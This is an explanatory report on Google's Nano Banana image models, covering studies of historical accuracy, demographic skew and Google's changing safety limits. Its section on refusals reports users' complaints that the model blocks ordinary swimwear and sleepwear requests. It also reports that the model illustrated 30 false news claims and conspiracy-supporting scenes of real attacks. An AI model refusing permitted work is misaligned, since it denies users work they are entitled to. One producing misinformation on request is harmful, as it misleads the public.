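Google released Nano Banana Pro on 20 November 2025. *Build with Nano Banana 2, our best image generation and editing model* (Fortin and Alessio, 2026) introduced the next version on 26 February 2026. Android Central's *Nano Banana 2 is now Google's default image generation model* reported that it was available to all Gemini users, not just subscribers. Nano Banana 2.1 followed on 6 October (Schwartz, 2026, *Nano Banana 2.1 Now In Google AI Mode In Search*). Subscribers get this newest model, but anyone can generate images in every language and country where the Gemini app is available,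 according to Google's product page, *Nano Banana 2.1*.

The Nano Banana models also work differently from Imagen 2 and Imagen 3, because they are versions of Gemini that produce pictures themselves. Google built Nano Banana Pro on Gemini 3 Pro, and its launch post, *Introducing Nano Banana Pro*, credits that model's reasoning and knowledge of the world with making pictures more accurate. A model with information about who served in the German army in 1943 can in principle use it when drawing a soldier. But the app can still add its own instructions, so the new design doesn't rule out more historically false pictures.

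### Diversity instructions and historical accuracy

*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured the trade-off behind February's historical errors. Google had switched off Gemini's images of people, so the researchers tested DALL-E 3 and an older open model, Stable Diffusion 2, instead. They assembled 756 cases, each a group of participants in a historical event, and used a language model to label the races or genders in each group based on Wikipedia articles. Two human checkers judged 92.5% of a sample of the race labels correct.

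For each case, the researchers asked for a picture of the faces of representative members of the group. They then repeated the request with a diversity instruction, such as "from diverse racial groups". A classifier sorted the faces into seven racial groups. The accuracy score was the share of those groups that the picture correctly included or left out.

Suppose everyone in the real group was white, as with the Founding Fathers, and the picture shows white, Black and East Asian men. The picture is right about five of the seven groups, which gives an accuracy of 71%. It also shows two groups too many, which gives an excess of 29%. DALL-E 3's average results for race were:

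| Request to DALL-E 3 | Accuracy | Excess groups |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 64.9% | 19.0% |
| With the diversity instruction | 56.6% | 28.4% |
| With the instruction and step-by-step reasoning | 64.8% | 21.1% |
| With the instruction and facts recalled by a language model | 66.1% | 22.0% |
| With the instruction and facts retrieved from Wikipedia | 68.6% | 15.0% |

The diversity instruction raised the number of groups DALL-E 3 got wrong from roughly 2.5 to 3 out of seven. A second wording of the instruction had about the same effect. Stable Diffusion 2's accuracy fell less, from 63.7% to 60.8% with one wording and 58.6% with the other.

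This is good evidence that an instruction of the kind Google probably used can cause false history. But DALL-E 3 was often wrong even on the plain request, so removing the instruction would not have made it accurate. (Some of the apparent errors are probably mistakes by the classifier or in the labels.)

DALL-E 3 did best when the researchers kept the diversity instruction and added facts about the event's participants to the prompt. A language model took these facts from Wikipedia passages, and with them DALL-E 3 scored higher than it had on the plain request. That suggests an app could keep its diversity tuning and still draw the past more accurately. However, DALL-E 3 was still wrong about two of the seven groups on average. The test covered only historical events, so it can't show how the method would affect a request for an image of a doctor.

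Google later gave its own models access to similar information. Elijah Lawal, the global communications manager for the Gemini app, said in The Verge's *Google's AI model is getting really good at spoofing phone photos* that Nano Banana Pro could connect to Google Search. Google also tested Nano Banana 2 with both text and image search, according to Google DeepMind's model card, or short technical summary, *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026). Search improves accuracy only if the model looks up who took part in an event before drawing them.

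### How image models picture the past

Historical errors also have sources other than diversity instructions. In *Synthetic History*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025) generated 30,000 images with FLUX.1 Schnell and two versions of Stable Diffusion, three open models, none of them Google's. Every prompt had the form "A person [activity] in the [time period]". They combined 100 activities, such as listening to music, with ten periods from the seventeenth century to the twenty-first, and made ten images of each combination with each model.

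To find anachronisms, the researchers had a language model list objects that would be out of place in each scene. Three models that can interpret images then voted on whether those objects appeared in the pictures. Stable Diffusion 3 did worst, with anachronisms in 20% of its nineteenth-century pictures and 25% of those set in the 1930s. The pictures included headphones in the eighteenth century and a laptop in the 1930s. These rates are approximate, because the automated verdicts agreed with those of human judges only 75% of the time.

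The gender and race of the people pictured often seemed wrong too. FLUX.1 drew too many men cooking in earlier centuries, and too many women in scenes of seventeenth- and eighteenth-century education. All three models generally drew too many white people, but the share of non-white people jumped in some categories, such as farming and religion. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić suspected that the models relied on associations with the activity and gave too little weight to the date.

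The researchers' standard of comparison was weak, however. No census covers "a person cooking in the 17th century", so they asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to estimate a plausible mixture of people. They presented these estimates as a rough guide to large errors, not as historical fact. The anachronisms are firmer evidence because laptops, for example, did not exist in the 1930s.

The models also associated each period with a style of picture. For images set in the 1910s and 1930s, for example, all three mostly produced black-and-white pictures. A period style can make a false picture look authentic. In PetaPixel's *Google’s Nano Banana Pro AI Model Further Erodes Trust in Photos* (2025), a reviewer used Nano Banana Pro to try to recreate "Lunch atop a Skyscraper", the 1932 photograph of eleven workers eating on a steel beam. The model drew thirteen workers, some with distorted faces,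 but its imitation of old film was impressive, including the scratches.

*Google's Nano Banana Pro generates excellent conspiracy fuel*, published by The Verge in November 2025, reported a more troubling result. Testers asked the free version of Nano Banana Pro for a handful of scenes from a terrorist attack and a political assassination, including one that would support a conspiracy theory. The model generated all of them, some in photorealistic style, and recognised both events although the testers had named neither.

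That is a marked change from February 2024, when Gemini did not account for what "1943" and "German soldier" implied together. But a model that recognises the event can still produce a false picture. If the user asks for something that never happened, better historical knowledge can make the falsehood more convincing.

Google now advertises its image models' historical accuracy. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) says Nano Banana Pro can produce "historically accurate scenes", and the company repeated the phrase for Nano Banana 2. It also acknowledged that both models were still limited in factuality.

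Google tested factuality by asking people to compare pictures from different models. On educational material, Nano Banana Pro with search scored 1169 and the first Nano Banana scored 1050. On the standard Elo scale, that gap means people would prefer the newer model's picture about two times in three. But neither model card has a score for whether historical scenes show the right kinds of people.

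The new models therefore seem better at recognising historical settings, but these trials are too small to give an error rate. None of them repeated the February requests for German soldiers, popes or senators.

### Refusals of harmless requests

Users have complained that Nano Banana Pro refuses ordinary requests, though not the kind that caused the 2024 controversy. In *Possible regression in IMAGE_SAFETY filtering for Nano Banana Pro*, a thread on Google's forum for AI developers, one user described building a tool that lets shoppers see themselves in different clothes. The tool worked for office wear and hiking gear but often failed for sleepwear and beachwear, even when the prompt ruled out sexual content.

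A user in a second thread, *Nano Banana Pro*, reported that words such as "bikini" and "swimwear" now often led to a block. The user, who had relied on the model for advertising pictures, blamed a change in Google's filters.

If these accounts are accurate, they describe over-refusal, since swimwear is a normal thing to advertise. But they come from people with a reason to complain, and they don't show how many similar requests succeeded. They also concern clothing and filters against sexual images, so they are not evidence that Google's models still refuse to draw white people.

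The safeguards were too weak for other requests. NewsGuard (2025), a company that tracks misinformation, asked Nano Banana Pro to illustrate 30 false claims about politicians, public health and well-known brands, and it produced images for all 30. NewsGuard published the results on 3 December 2025, two weeks after Google released the model.

Google might reasonably have refused these requests, so the test doesn't measure how often the model refuses harmless ones. It does show that the model was not too cautious in general that month. A system can still be too strict about swimwear and too lenient about false news pictures, because a filter for sexual images doesn't detect false claims about politicians.

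Neither the forum complaints nor the NewsGuard test included the matched requests needed to settle the charge of anti-white bias.

### Who appears when the request leaves it open

The evidence on default skew is much more substantial. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) tested the versions of the first Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 available on 28 January 2026. He prompted each model with "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic", and generated 400 images per prompt (1,600 per model). He then used automated classifiers to estimate the race, gender and age of the main figure in each image.

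| Main figure | Nano Banana | GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 95.9% | 96.9% |
| Latino or Hispanic | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| Middle Eastern | 1.4% | 0% |
| Black | 0% | 2.4% |
| Asian | 0% | 0.4% |
| Women | 93.7% | 29.4% |
| Average age | 26.5 | 31.7 |

The classifier identified no Black or Asian people in Nano Banana's 1,600 pictures. This is nearly the reverse of the complaint in February 2024 that Gemini would not show white people.

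The gender result is also unexpected, because the default skew evidently changed direction between models. In Google's own tests, Imagen 3 drew more men than women when requests left gender open. Nano Banana drew women for 99% of the "a person" images and 99.5% of the "someone" images. At 99.5%, a user who asked for four pictures of "someone" would get four women about 98% of the time. The two sets of tests used different prompts and classifiers, so the exact size of the change is unknown, but the difference is far too large to dismiss.

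Automated classifiers make mistakes and reduce race and gender to a few categories based on appearance. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić compared Balestri's classification software, DeepFace, with another program on 5,000 of their own images. The two programs gave the same result for gender in 95.9% of cases and for race in 90.8%. Errors on that scale could change the exact percentages, but they could not make a balanced set of pictures appear 96% white.

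Balestri also measured skin colour directly. After correcting for lighting, he masked out the eyes, lips and other features and matched the remaining skin to the Monk Skin Tone scale. Nano Banana's average was between 4.2 and 5.1, depending on the prompt, while GPT Image 1.5 stayed close to 3.5. Nano Banana's figures had darker skin on average, even though the classifier identified almost all of them as white. Make-up may be part of the explanation, since Balestri noticed that the women often wore blush, which affects the colour reading.

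Google's tests of Imagen 3 measured skin tone, not perceived race. A model can score better on skin tone without generating a wider range of ethnic groups. Balestri's result does not show that this happened with Imagen 3, but it is a reason not to treat the two measures as equivalent.

Another important limit of the audit is that Balestri used Nano Banana through Google Cloud, where developers send requests directly to the model, rather than through the Gemini app. Any instructions the app adds would not have affected his results, so app users in January 2026 may have seen a more varied mixture than he did. Google made Nano Banana 2 the default a month later.

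Still, the audit supports the critics who doubted that a newer model would remove the stereotypes learned from training pictures. Google has also published less on the subject than it did for Imagen 3. The Google DeepMind model cards for Nano Banana Pro and Nano Banana 2 compare the models on picture quality, editing and text, but give no figures on the gender, age or skin tone of the people the models generate.

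### What became of the August 2024 limits

One of the three exclusions Google announced in August 2024, on photorealistic, identifiable individuals, no longer holds in its original form. In April 2026, Google recommended Nano Banana 2 on its help page to users who want to see themselves with different hairstyles or in different places, and a realistic picture of a user shows an identifiable individual.

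The change goes beyond users' own faces. PetaPixel described a Reddit user's highly realistic Nano Banana Pro image of famous people in the technology industry, a kind of picture Google had ruled out in August 2024. NewsGuard's test also included false claims about politicians.

Google now appears to rely more on rules about how people use the pictures. BGR's *Google's Nano Banana Is Highlighting A Big Problem With AI Image Generation* reported that Google's policies prohibit misinformation and restrict the use of other people's images without consent. The consent rule is harder to enforce than a ban on identifiable people, because a photograph doesn't show whether the person in it agreed.

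The position on minors and violence is less clear. Both model cards list child sexual abuse material and sexually explicit content among the things Google DeepMind's safety policies aim to prevent. Neither card mentions a general ban on drawing minors or a ban on gore, but the lists are not complete. Google's help page doesn't mention the three exclusions either, though it still bars people under 18 from generating images with a personal account.

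Photo editing also created a risk that was smaller in 2024. In ISPR's *Why Google’s new Nano Banana means you can never trust a photo* (2025), a reviewer who altered real photographs with the first Nano Banana wrote that edits that once took a skilled editor days now took seconds. Google has since had to withdraw at least one AI image feature, which it removed from Google Earth a day after launch, according to Fortune's *Google quietly discontinues its Earth AI feature a day after its rollout* (2026).

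Google has strengthened its labelling. According to Google's *Nano Banana 2*, it combines its SynthID watermark with Content Credentials, an industry standard for attaching a record of how a file was made.
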